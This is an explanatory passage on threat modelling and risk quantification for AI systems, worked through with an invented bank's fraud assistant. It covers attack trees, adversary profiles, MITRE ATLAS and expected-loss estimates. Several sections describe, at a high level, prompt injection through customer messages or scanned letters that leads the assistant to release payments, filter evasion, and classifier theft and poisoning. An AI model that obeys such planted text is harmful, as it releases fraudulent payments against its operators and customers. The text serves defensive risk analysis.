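These methods produce a long list of weaknesses but provide little information about how an attacker would choose among them. An attack tree arranges the weaknesses around a single goal, which sits at the top and is divided into smaller goals until each is a single action. Schneier introduced attack trees in 1999, according to *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025). The attacker needs to achieve only one of the branches under an OR node, but all of those under an AND node. *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (2026) also uses a sequential AND node for steps that must be completed in a particular order.

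To find the cheapest attack, the team estimates what each action would cost the attacker and works upwards:

- at an AND node, cost = the sum of the costs of all the branches
- at an OR node, cost = the lowest cost among the branches.

The fictional bank draws an attack tree for getting a fraudulent payment released and estimates what three routes would cost an attacker. A filter that screens customers' text for hidden instructions would add €15,000 to the cost of planting text, because the attacker would have to develop wording that gets past it.

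| Route | What the attacker must do | Cost without the filter | Cost with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Copy the model and compute payments that it will pass | €80,000 | €80,000 |
| Bribery | Pay an analyst to release the payment | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Planted text | Write text that makes the assistant release it, and get past any filter | €2,500 | €17,500 |

The attacker needs only one of the three routes, so the cost at the top of the tree is that of the cheapest route. Without the filter, this is planting text, at €2,500. With the filter, the attacker has to write the text and also defeat the filter. An AND node joins these two steps, so their costs are added: €2,500 + €15,000 = €17,500. The filter makes planting text seven times as expensive, but it is still the cheapest route.

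The bank can only guess at these costs, so it matters how large an error would change its ranking of the routes. Without the filter, the planted text would have to cost 12 times the estimate to match bribery. With the filter, an error of about 70% would be enough, so the filter makes the ranking less certain as well as making the attack more expensive. Costs also vary with the attacker, since an analyst's brother-in-law may be able to bribe him for much less than €30,000. Money may not be the main constraint either. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) notes that analysts also use trees to find the attack that is quickest, needs the least skill or is most likely to succeed. Choosing the cheapest route assumes that attackers prefer easy ways in, which the record of real attacks broadly supports.

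Adding up the cheapest option for each step can overstate the minimum cost of an attack when one action completes several steps. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) describes an intruder who has to pass a turnstile and then an office door. The cheapest option at each obstacle is to distract a guard for $30 and sneak in for $80, a total of $110. A forged badge costs $100, more than either option, but it opens both. The remedy is to list each complete set of actions that reaches the goal and count every action once. A bribed employee could likewise provide several of the steps that an attack on a bank requires, and the team should count the bribe only once.

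A more serious weakness is that a tree contains only the branches somebody thought of. Shostack + Friends observe that trees record an analysis but give no guidance on finding other routes. The invented bank's tree has no branch for a fraudster who adjusts payments by trial and error, as in scenario A, or for one who steals an analyst's password. The password theft would have come up under spoofing in STRIDE. The €17,500 is therefore the lowest cost among the routes the bank has priced, and a cheaper one may exist.

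### How defences change what is worth testing

An organisation's security posture is the set of defences it has in place and how well they work. Early attack trees left defences out. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* belongs to a line of research that adds them as nodes, each of which can disable an attacker's step. The paper aims to find the defences that raise the attacker's costs most for the least expense. By that standard, the invented bank would gain little from better protection for its classifier file. The protection might raise the cost of the first route from €80,000 to €200,000, but an attacker would already choose to plant text for €17,500 instead.

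A defence's effect also depends on which step of the attack it obstructs. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which models a healthcare system built around a language model, separates an attack's preconditions from its execution. Planting text at the bank has two preconditions: the payer's words must reach the prompt, and the assistant must have the authority to release payments. The filter makes execution harder but leaves both preconditions in place. If the bank withdrew the assistant's authority, this route would close however the text was worded, and the cheapest remaining route would be bribery at €30,000.

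The bank would then have good reason to test something else, such as whether a single analyst can release a payment without a colleague noticing. The filter alone does not justify that switch, because it would have to add more than €27,500 to the cost of planting text before bribery became cheaper. Scenario B remains the first to test, but the test has to change, because a tester who sends the old wording will learn only that the filter detects it.

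All of this depends on the €15,000 estimate, which holds only if the filter works as the bank expects. If the filter screens incoming messages but not the text of scanned letters, a fraudster can avoid it by sending a letter, and his cost falls back to about €2,500. An untested defence is therefore worth testing, particularly when its failure would change the ranking of the scenarios. The same applies when a team has left a branch off its tree because a control supposedly rules it out. For example, if the bank omitted the stolen password because analysts must also confirm each login on their phones, it should check that every account requires this.

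Test results suggest caution about filters and similar defences. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) adapted STRIDE to AI systems and tested the method on one chatbot, using black-box access. The attack success rate fell from 80% to 15% in a sandbox (an isolated test environment). Despite this large improvement, about one attack in seven still succeeded, and a fraudster can send more than one message. Results from one chatbot are also weak evidence of how another system would fare, or of how defences would hold up against an attacker who has a copy of them to practise on.

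A defence that passed a test last year may no longer protect the system. Leath and Huang found that threat models go out of date as developers add tools or reword an agent's instructions. Their program can compare each proposed code change with the previous version and report only the threats that the change introduces. It works mainly on the first three layers of MAESTRO, where the evidence is in the code. It would not detect that the invented bank's analysts had started pasting customers' emails into the case notes, which gives attackers a new path to the assistant without any change to the code.

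## Who would attack, and what the record of attacks shows

The invented bank's attack tree gives each route the same price for every attacker. Real attackers differ in what they can afford, what they can already reach and how long they will wait, so a route that suits one may be useless to another. An adversary profile describes one kind of attacker by goal, resources, access and habits. Security teams build profiles from the organisation's logs and from threat intelligence, meaning information from outside the organisation about attackers.

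### Building an adversary profile

Threat intelligence includes police warnings, security firms' reports and whatever other victims are willing to share. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac et al., 2024) describes a scheme run by MITRE in which trusted contributors exchange anonymised data on AI incidents. An incident report can cover the affected system and users, the attacker, and how the victim detected the attack. The partners in the wider project included FS-ISAC, through which financial firms warn one another about threats.

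The bank can get local detail from its own logs. Suppose they show that several accounts were opened in the same week and that each sent a few small payments and then a large one. If other banks report the same pattern from a group that buys stolen identity documents, the bank can reasonably treat the accounts as the work of one group and add both the payment pattern and the buying of stolen documents to its profile.

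Logs are biased, however, because they identify mainly the frauds that the bank caught. A fraudulent payment that passes the classifier looks like any other until a customer complains. A profile built only from held payments will therefore describe the clumsier attackers. The bank can partly correct this by tracing complaints back to the payments it let through.

Profiles are also often too vague to use. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, examined the safety policies of 12 AI developers and found that several used labels such as "well-resourced" without explaining them. One company, Magic, instead described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Testers can imitate that attacker because they know how much time and computing to allow themselves.

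Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers:

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing AI tools | Does what specialists had thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery of the field |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more people |
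| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large facilities, sustained over time |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

The analyst chooses a tier for each attribute, or a range of tiers if there is little evidence. One of Zhang's examples is a criminal group of five people with good technical skills and up to $1 million, but little knowledge of their target and at most a week to work. Another is a graduate researcher working alone with expert knowledge, several months and almost no money. A test designed for one would reveal little about the other, even though someone might call both "moderately capable".

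Zhang made the taxonomy for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. These developers want to know who might use their model to attack others, but the bank wants to know who might attack its own models. The bank would therefore have to reinterpret several attributes. Technical sophistication, for example, measures how well an attacker can run or modify a model they have, and the bank would have to read it as skill at manipulating someone else's model. The taxonomy has no attribute for goals or habits, and it covers access only indirectly, by counting an insider's position as infrastructure.

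The boundaries between tiers do not transfer well either. Zhang based the financial tiers largely on the cost of terrorist plots, which is poor evidence of what payment fraudsters spend. Some tiers are also open to interpretation. The criminal group in the example rents its infrastructure, but Zhang places it in the tier for attackers who own and control theirs. Zhang assessed the taxonomy's quality against a published checklist, which cannot show whether two analysts would choose the same tiers for the same attacker. The attributes still give the bank a useful list of things to find out, if it adds goals, access and habits.

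### A fraud group and an insider

The invented bank draws up two profiles, using Zhang's tiers for money, time and organisation and plain descriptions for the rest.

| | Fraud group | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get money out before the victims notice | Pass fraudulent payments through relatives' accounts |
| Access | Payments, messages and letters, like any customer | Enters verdicts, edits case notes, releases payments |
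| Skills | Good at payment fraud; uses public chatbots to write messages | Knows which details make a payment look suspicious |
| Organisation | Five people with an informal leader | Works alone |
| Money | $1,000 to $50,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time | A week to a month | More than six months |
| Habits | Sends small test payments first; reuses wording that has worked | Keeps to a normal workload; chooses cases that colleagues rarely check |

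The group's budget rules out one route in the bank's attack tree. Copying the classifier and computing payments that it will pass would cost €80,000, more than the group has. The group can afford to plant text in a message, even with the filter in place, or to bribe an analyst. It can also probe the classifier by trial and error, as in scenario A, which fits the group's habit of sending small test payments. If the group belonged in the next financial tier ($50,000 to $1 million), the expensive route would be available. The bank should therefore examine its evidence for the group's budget more closely than details that would not change the list of routes.

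Scenario C, the corruption of the training data, requires the most patience because the attacker has to wait for the monthly retraining. It therefore suits the insider better than a group that wants its money within weeks. An outsider who broke in to change verdicts would also risk discovery while waiting. Zhang cites the security firm Mandiant, whose investigations found that intruders in 2025 had been inside a network for a median of 14 days before detection. But about four in ten intrusions lasted longer than 30 days, which is long enough to include at least one retraining, so the bank cannot rule out an outsider. Even if the bank caught the intruder before the retraining, it would still have to find and remove the changed verdicts.

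The evidence for the insider's profile is much weaker. The logs contain everything he did, but a deliberately false verdict looks the same as an honest mistake. The bank could compare each analyst's verdicts with later customer complaints and look for edits to case notes by people who weren't working on the case. Until such checks find something, most of this profile is assumption, and the bank should label it that way so that nobody later mistakes it for threat intelligence.

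The two attackers might also work together. If other banks report that fraud groups are recruiting staff, the invented bank should add a third profile that combines the insider's access with the group's money. It could also consult the Fight Fraud Framework, a catalogue of fraudsters' tactics and techniques that appears in the *Blog Posts* of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense.

### ATT&CK, the catalogue of conventional attacks

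Profiles are easier to compare when everyone uses the same names for what attackers do. For conventional attacks, many security teams take these names from MITRE ATT&CK, which MITRE (2026) describes as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques "grounded in real-world observations". A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a network. A technique is a general way of achieving that aim, such as logging in with somebody else's account. A procedure is the exact way one attacker carried out a technique, such as buying an analyst's password from a particular criminal market and logging in at night from a rented server.

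The October 2026 edition of ATT&CK, version 20, describes 182 groups of attackers and 61 campaigns (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Its section on company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, which are narrower forms of a technique. ATT&CK links each group to the techniques that investigators have seen it use, so the invented bank can look up a group that steals cloud passwords and learn what it usually does next. This is most useful for scenario D.

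### ATLAS and attacks on AI

MITRE's companion catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI-enabled systems. The July 2026 edition of its data, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), defines 16 tactics. They fall roughly into five stages, although an attacker may skip some or return to them:

| Stage | ATLAS tactics | Example at the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing | Reconnaissance; resource development | Fraudsters read about the assistant and open accounts |
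| Getting in | Initial access; AI model access; execution | A customer's message reaches the assistant |
| Extending control | Persistence; privilege escalation; defence evasion; credential access; discovery; lateral movement; command and control | A thief with one cloud password finds another that opens the database of verdicts |
| Preparing the final attack | Collection; AI attack staging | The thief copies the classifier and searches for payments that it will pass |
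| Doing harm | Exfiltration; impact | Customer records leave the bank, or a fraudulent payment does |

Fourteen of the 16 tactics have a direct counterpart in ATT&CK. The exceptions are AI model access and AI attack staging. AI model access includes indirect contact through a product, so a customer who writes to the bank's assistant already has that access. AI attack staging covers preparation such as poisoning a model, training a substitute model to practise on or crafting inputs to fool the target model. MITRE warns that attackers can do some of this work offline, which makes it hard to counter. Work done offline would also leave no entries in the bank's logs.

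MITRE (2026) counted 101 techniques under the tactics in the May 2026 ATLAS data. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives a total of 170, which probably includes sub-techniques, along with 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. ATLAS has grown quickly, from 13 case studies when MITRE (2021) launched it to 33 by September 2025.

Some of the newer techniques closely match the bank's scenarios. In scenario B, the planted text is a prompt injection, and the release of the payment is what MITRE calls AI agent tool invocation. Planting a false line in the case notes for later use is similar to another entry, poisoning an agent's memory. The bank can use these names to search for similar cases and describe its own attacks to other banks.

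The mitigations are defences that can stop a technique from succeeding. Colter and colleagues describe several, including listing the models and data that make up a product and logging every use of a model. A mitigation's presence in ATLAS doesn't show how well it works, so the bank would still have to test it.

Since 2025 ATLAS has also labelled each technique with its maturity, meaning the level of evidence that it works. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

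- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in research.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

A filter on the ATLAS website lets users separate mature threats from emerging ones (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). MITRE now also publishes monthly releases and rapid reports on major incidents, so new evidence should reach users sooner.

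The labels do not measure how likely a technique is to be used. In the July 2026 data, acquiring an organisation's publicly available models and datasets is Realized, but reading its technical blogs is only Feasible. Criminals have surely read company blogs, since it is free and takes no special skill. They have little reason to tell anyone, and the company would struggle to distinguish them from other readers. A low label may therefore mean only that nobody could observe the technique in use. A single incident is enough to make a technique Realized, so a high label does not mean that the technique is common.

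### One case study, step by step

ATLAS case studies break an attack into steps and assign each step to a tactic. One of them describes an exercise in which Microsoft's own red team set out to disrupt an internal service on Azure, the company's cloud platform:

1. **Reconnaissance:** the team gathered information about the model behind the service.
2. **Initial access:** it entered the network with a valid account.
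3. **Collection:** it found the model file and the training data.
4. **Exfiltration:** it copied both.
5. **AI attack staging:** working offline with the copy, it computed inputs that the model would misjudge.
6. **AI model access:** it reached the live model through an exposed interface.
7. **AI attack staging:** it submitted the inputs to check that they also worked on the live model.
8. **Impact:** it sent them again as the actual attack, and the model misjudged them.

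The first four steps are a conventional intrusion, and the fifth depends on them because the team needed a copy of the model to compute its inputs. The invented bank has so far treated stealing its classifier (scenario D) and evading it (scenario A) as separate attacks, but in this case study the theft made the evasion possible. A thief who already had the classifier file would not have to pay to copy the model, so evasion would cost him less than €80,000.

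This was an exercise, so it shows that the route works but not that a criminal would choose it. A criminal with a working account inside a bank may well find a quicker way to steal money than computing payments that fool a classifier.

ATLAS includes both observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups (MITRE, 2023). EC-Council calls all 57 entries "real-world case studies", which could mislead a reader into counting 57 crimes. A bank that wants to know what criminals do should exclude the demonstrations and use them separately as evidence of what is possible.

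Colter and colleagues summarise ShadowRay, a real incident involving Ray, software that spreads AI work across many computers. Ray's interface for submitting jobs did not check whether users had permission. Security scans did not look for this because there was a dispute over whether it was a vulnerability or an intended feature. Over seven months, unknown attackers submitted their own jobs, stole sensitive information and used the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. They did not need to fool or poison a model, because they could run jobs on the computers directly. One estimate put the cost of the hijacked machines and computing time at almost $1 billion.

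Criminals sometimes attack the model itself. MITRE's 2023 description mentions an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system that caused losses of more than $77 million. The attackers had to get past that model to reach the money, as they would with the invented bank's classifier.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argued that real attackers of machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics, while researchers concentrate on sophisticated ones. A gradient measures how a model's output would change if each part of its input changed slightly. An attacker who can compute it can find very small changes to an input that will fool the model, much as the Microsoft team did with its stolen copy.

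The paper presented three case studies from industry and reviewed recent research from the leading security conferences on attacks against machine learning. In one case study, the researchers examined phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to collect passwords, that a commercial detector had trouble identifying. The detector compared images, and the phishers had used tricks such as blurring or cropping the company's logo. These tricks require some understanding of how such detectors work but no mathematics.

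This evidence is persuasive about what phishers commonly do but less informative about rare attackers. A person looking at the page can see a blurred logo, but a study of this kind could miss some alterations computed to be invisible, because they are much harder to notice.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 broadly fits the paper's claim. Prompt injection has become a central concern for systems built on language models, and the attacker often needs only a well-chosen sentence. As far as the public record shows, researchers are still ahead of criminals. In September 2025 MITRE, working with the security firm Zenity, added 15 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS, most of them about AI agents. The same release included only one new case study.

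The attackers' own tools have changed more clearly. The October 2026 edition of ATT&CK includes a campaign against Mexican government infrastructure in which the attackers had help from AI. Sinha and colleagues note that such help makes attacks easier to carry out. This could eventually undermine the 2023 finding. If real attackers avoid gradients because calculating them takes time and expertise, an AI system that does the work removes much of the reason to avoid them. The invented bank's €80,000 estimate for the evasion route could therefore go out of date, and the bank should revisit it more often than its estimate for a bribe.

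### Should organisations test only what real attackers do?

Many security teams answer the shortage of tests with a simple rule: test what real attackers do. The argument for the rule has three premises:

1. An organisation can afford to test only a few attacks.
2. The record of past attacks is representative of the attacks that happen.
3. Past attacks predict future ones.

If all three are true, a documented attack is a better use of a test than an imagined one.

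Hardly anyone disputes that tests are scarce. Scarcity forces the bank to choose which attacks to test, but it isn't by itself a reason to favour documented ones. The time each test takes matters as well as the evidence behind it. The bank could post itself a letter containing planted text and see in an afternoon whether the filter catches it, whereas reproducing a documented intrusion into its cloud accounts might take weeks.

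The second premise is the weakest. ATLAS's 57 case studies cover many kinds of AI system, and some are exercises, so few are likely to resemble a bank's fraud assistant. Attacks are also under-reported, because one enters the record only if the victim notices it, realises that it involved AI and is willing to tell someone. The ShadowRay attackers operated for seven months, and an insider who falsifies a few verdicts each week could be even harder to detect. The record also reflects who contributes to it. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for the latest phase of work on ATLAS, almost all of them large companies. Five are banks, which makes ATLAS more relevant to the invented bank than to, say, a small clinic.

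Defenders of the rule can reasonably reply that, although missing reports leave the record incomplete, a team cannot tell from them which unreported attack to fear. A team that fills the gap from imagination may end up testing whatever its members find interesting. Anonymous sharing and careful use of the bank's own logs can reduce the gap. This is a strong argument against testing a scenario that nobody can connect to an actual weakness. It is weaker against scenario B, because the bank already knows that text from customers reaches the assistant and that the assistant can release money.

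The third premise is hard to apply to systems that change quickly. The invented bank may add a new tool to its assistant next month, and no past attack will have used it. Zhang similarly criticises ATT&CK and ATLAS as backward-looking because they are organised around observed behaviour. That criticism is fair for ATT&CK but only partly true of ATLAS, which also includes techniques that have worked only in research.

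A better defence of the third premise is that attackers' goals and habits change more slowly than their techniques. Suppose the bank's records show that the fraud group used to call customer service and claim that an analyst had already cleared a payment. The group will probably try the same story on the assistant. The bank can predict this without any documented attacks on similar assistants.

Attackers' past habits are a poorer guide when a new attack suddenly becomes cheap. Colter and colleagues mention researchers who recovered more than 10,000 pieces of training data from ChatGPT for $200 in query costs. At that price, the lack of a known criminal case is little comfort, because a criminal could follow the published research. ATLAS lists searching for existing studies of a model's weaknesses, and for ready-made code that exploits them, as a separate technique, and MITRE labels it Demonstrated.

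The rule is therefore a sound starting point but too strict to follow in every case. An undocumented attack is worth considering when the attack route is open, a known kind of attacker has the means to carry it out, and the harm would be serious. Some TIBER tests include a "scenario X" that can be used for such an attack.

By this standard, all four of the invented bank's scenarios remain candidates, but the evidence behind them differs. Scenario D has the most support, since stolen accounts are a standard part of conventional attacks and ATT&CK documents them in detail. Scenario A, in its trial-and-error form, matches the small test payments in the bank's logs. Scenario B involves a well-documented kind of attacker, but its target is too new to have much history. Scenario C depends on an insider whom the bank has largely had to imagine. A poorly documented attack could still be the most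 expensive of the four, because strong evidence that an attack happens does not mean its expected loss is high.

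## Scoring risk: likelihood, impact and expected loss

The invented bank can use the record of past attacks to judge how well documented its four scenarios are, but not how much it is likely to lose from each. That loss depends on likelihood (how often attackers try, and how likely they are to succeed, over a stated period) and impact (the harm if they succeed). Many organisations plot the two on a coloured grid, while others estimate both in numbers and multiply them. Microsoft rejects multiplication for very large AI systems and wants risks prioritised by impact alone.

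### The likelihood-by-impact matrix

A risk matrix has bands of likelihood on one axis and bands of impact on the other, and the colour of each cell shows the priority. According to JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, green in the oil industry means the risk is acceptable, yellow means monitor it and reduce it if possible, and red means the company has to act. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, finds matrices very effective for getting timely results in a workshop, but accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings.

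Suppose two risks fall in the risk-matrix cell for "one to ten times a year" and "€100,000 to €1 million". One happens once a year and costs €100,000. The other happens ten times a year and costs €1 million each time, or €10 million a year. The second costs a hundred times as much per year, but the matrix gives both the same colour. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calls this range compression and found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

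A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably belong in the highest frequency band. The one-ounce spill counts as negligible damage and is rated medium, while the ten-pound spill is rated high. The leak that loses about five times as much fuel therefore gets the lower priority. The example assumes that only the total matters, which may not be true if spilling ten pounds at once does damage that small spills would not.

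Risk matrices perform worst when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Suppose that every hazard's frequency and severity, each on a scale from 0 to 1, add up to 0.75, and that a matrix divides both scales at 0.5. The matrix rates a hazard with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 as low, because both values are below 0.5. Its risk, frequency times severity, is 0.14. A hazard with a frequency of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 gets a medium rating because its frequency is high, but its risk is only 0.035. Every hazard rated medium here has a lower risk than every hazard rated low, so ranking them at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

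Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this problem in data on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from transfused blood. The more severe infections were rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. The largest risk in the "low" category was a thousand times the smallest, but the infections rated medium were still larger risks than those rated low. The order reversed only after the researchers added artificial data points derived from a curve fitted to the real ones. This is modest reassurance, because none of the real infections fell in the high categories, so the data could hardly test them. The researchers conclude that organisations should keep using the matrix to inform decisions but not to determine them.

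Julian Talbot replies to Cox that the only table of consequences in the 2008 article is a poor example and lacks proper descriptions of likelihood. Better descriptions would help two people choose the same cell. But they would not fix range compression, because the cell that runs from €100,000 to €10 million a year already has clear limits.

Better matrix design can remove some faults. Cox set out three conditions for a sound matrix, which Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) summarises: every red risk should be larger than every green one, risks of equal size should share a colour as far as possible, and a small change in an estimate should never turn a green risk red. However, JPT reports that most of the oil-industry papers in one review used matrices in which some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. Work on matrix design also continues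 in other fields. Taggart (2025), for example, offers a mathematical framework for hazard warnings that forecasters derive from a matrix.

Some teams number the bands from 1 to 5 and multiply the likelihood number by the impact number. Krisper objects that the numbers only put the bands in order, so their product has no defined meaning. For example, each band might cover values ten times as large as the band below. A risk in band 1 for likelihood and band 5 for impact is then a hundred times rarer and a hundred times more severe than a risk in band 3 for both, so the two have about the same expected loss. Multiplying the band numbers gives 5 for the first risk and 9 for the second, so the method undervalues rare, severe risks.

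Labels also affect how well people read a matrix. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix were no better at comparing risks than people who read a short paragraph. In the second, each band stood for values five times as large as the one before. Labelling the bands 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 raised the average score from 7.61 to 10.39 out of 18, but participants still got about four in ten questions wrong. Professional risk managers might do better, but managers who use a matrix once a year may not.

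### Expected loss

Expected loss avoids the bands by multiplying the estimates themselves:

expected loss per year = attempts per year × probability of success × loss per success

The invented bank first defines one attempt as a whole campaign, because fraudsters who send 50 similar payments in a week are making one attack. A successful campaign in scenario B, for example, costs €400,000. If that were all stolen money, it would take at least 40 payments, since the assistant can release at most €10,000 at a time.

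| Scenario | Attempts a year | Probability of success | Loss per success | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: payments shaped to pass the classifier | 12 | 0.3 | €50,000 | €180,000 |
| B: planted text releases held payments | 2 | 0.25 | €400,000 | €200,000 |
| C: false verdicts corrupt the training data | 0.05 | 0.4 | €8 million | €160,000 |
| D: stolen cloud credentials | 0.2 | 0.2 | €3 million | €120,000 |

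Ranking the scenarios by expected loss gives the order B, A, C, D. Ranking them by impact alone gives C, D, B, A, which moves A from second to last and D from last to second.

An expected loss is a long-run average and does not predict the loss in any particular year. Attackers try scenario C about once in 20 years and succeed in 40% of attempts, so the bank would lose €8 million to C about once in 50 years and nothing in the other years. In scenario A, attackers succeed three or four times in an ordinary year, so the bank's annual losses from A should stay much closer to the expected €180,000.

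A matrix would have done a poor job of separating these scenarios. Suppose its bands each cover a tenfold range, such as one to ten successes a year and €10,000 to €100,000 per success. C and D would share a cell, and A and B would have one each. Each of these cells would cover expected losses from €10,000 to €1 million, so a consistently coloured matrix would give all four scenarios the same colour. The bank's scenarios also get rarer as they get more expensive, the pattern Cox warned about.

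The formula ranks B first, but only narrowly. If B's probability of success were 22% instead of 25%, its expected loss would be €176,000 and A would come first. If attackers tried C once in 15 years instead of once in 20, C would come first with about €213,000. Nobody at the bank can estimate these probabilities and frequencies that precisely, so the figures are better evidence that the four scenarios have similar expected losses than that any one of them comes first.

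The multiplication is still worth doing because it helps people see where they disagree. Two managers who argue over whether B is yellow or red may not know why they disagree. If each writes down the three numbers, they might find that they agree about the loss and the chance of success, and differ only over how many fraudsters will try.

### Ranges, experts and simulation

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) is a widely used framework for estimating cyber risk in money. It splits risk into how often losses occur and how much each one costs. It then splits that frequency into how often attackers act and how likely an attack is to cause a loss, so the invented bank's three numbers fit the framework. FAIR also separates primary losses, such as stolen money and investigation costs, from secondary losses that follow when other people react, such as fines or customers leaving. Secondary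 losses could easily make up most of the €3 million in scenario D.

Analysts who use FAIR usually enter a range for each number instead of a single figure. When there is little data, experts have to estimate the range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the IDEA procedure (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first works alone and gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them separately, and the researchers combine the revised estimates. Asking experts to state their confidence is meant to curb the common tendency to give ranges that are too narrow.

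A best guess can still mislead, even from a careful expert. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, note that experts tend to report the most likely value, which can differ a good deal from the average. Expected loss requires the average. Suppose the €8 million in scenario C were only the most likely loss, and the plausible range ran from €2 million to €40 million. Both papers by Murray and colleagues use a standard formula for the average in such cases:

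average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

This gives (2 + 32 + 40) ÷ 6, or about €12.3 million. C's expected loss would rise from €160,000 to about €247,000, overtaking B's if the other estimates stayed the same. The bank should therefore ask its experts for the worst plausible loss, because they won't reveal it if asked only about the typical loss.

Monte Carlo simulation draws one value at random from each range, multiplies the values, records the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution of possible losses instead of a single figure. Krisper recommends presenting it as a loss exceedance curve, which gives the chance of losing more than any chosen amount in a year, and comparing the curve with the losses the organisation is willing to bear.

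Even without ranges, such a curve would show the invented bank its chance of a very large loss, which the expected losses do not show. If successful attacks occur independently at the rates in the table, the bank has about a 6% chance of losing more than €2.5 million in a year, almost all of it from C and D. It has about a 2% chance of losing more than €5 million, almost all of it from C. A director worried about a disastrous year would look at C first, although it ranks third by expected loss.

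A simulation's results depend on its assumptions about how its inputs are related. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore the link between the probability of success and the number of attackers, although more people may attack once they hear that an attack works. When that happens, multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate understates the expected loss. This could matter for scenario B. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to resist planted text well or badly. If it resists well, one group a year tries, with a 10% chance of success. If it resists badly, three groups a year try, each with a 40% chance. The averages are still two attempts a year and a 25% success rate, which would give 0.5 successes a year and an expected loss of €200,000. But the expected number of successes is (0.1 + 1.2) ÷ 2 = 0.65 a year, so the expected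 loss is €260,000.

### Quantitative models of AI-assisted attacks

The two papers by Murray and colleagues belong to a set of three from December 2025, written mainly by researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. Like Zhang's taxonomy, they concern attackers who use AI against others, so their figures do not apply to the invented bank, although their method of selecting and estimating scenarios largely does.

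The researchers began by listing types of attacker, target and attack. According to the methodology paper, these gave 560 possible combinations, far too many to model. For the cyber study, the researchers favoured combinations that had been common and removed unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking a power grid. They also removed near-duplicates and any scenario in which AI would make little difference. Nine scenarios remained, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In two pairs, the scenarios differed only in the size of the target, so that the researchers could see whether AI lets attackers take on better-defended victims.

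The invented bank could prune its list this way, but the preference for common attacks would count against C, which has little history. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias towards the past but argue that entirely new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That argument is more convincing for ransomware than for the bank's new assistant.

For each scenario, the researchers estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the harm. Separating the first two is useful because they can change for different reasons. A cheap new tool may attract more fraudsters, or it may let existing ones work faster. To estimate the probability of success, the researchers divided the attack into ATT&CK tactics and estimated how likely each step is to succeed if the previous ones have. Multiplying these probabilities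 gives the probability that the whole attack succeeds. For example, an attack with five steps that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds only about 33% of the time.

If an attacker can try two independent methods, the probability that at least one works is P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B). For example, a fraudster might be able to plant text in a message or in a scanned letter, each with a 30% chance of success. If he tried both, he would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. If trying one method alerted the bank and ruled out the other, his chance would stay at 30%.

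Dividing an attack into more steps makes each step easier to estimate, but the estimates then leave out any route that nobody has listed. An expert can allow for such routes when answering the broad question "Will they get in?" The methodology paper therefore advises dividing an attack only until an expert can estimate each step, and leaving a step whole if there are already data on how often it succeeds.

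The human part of the cyber study was slow and small. The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. They worked on a single scenario, ransomware against a smaller company, and each gave 50 estimates per round. They differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than over probabilities, perhaps simply because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a quantity has no upper limit. One expert seems to have overlooked the baseline figure, giving an estimate only a third as large even though the question was how much AI would increase it.

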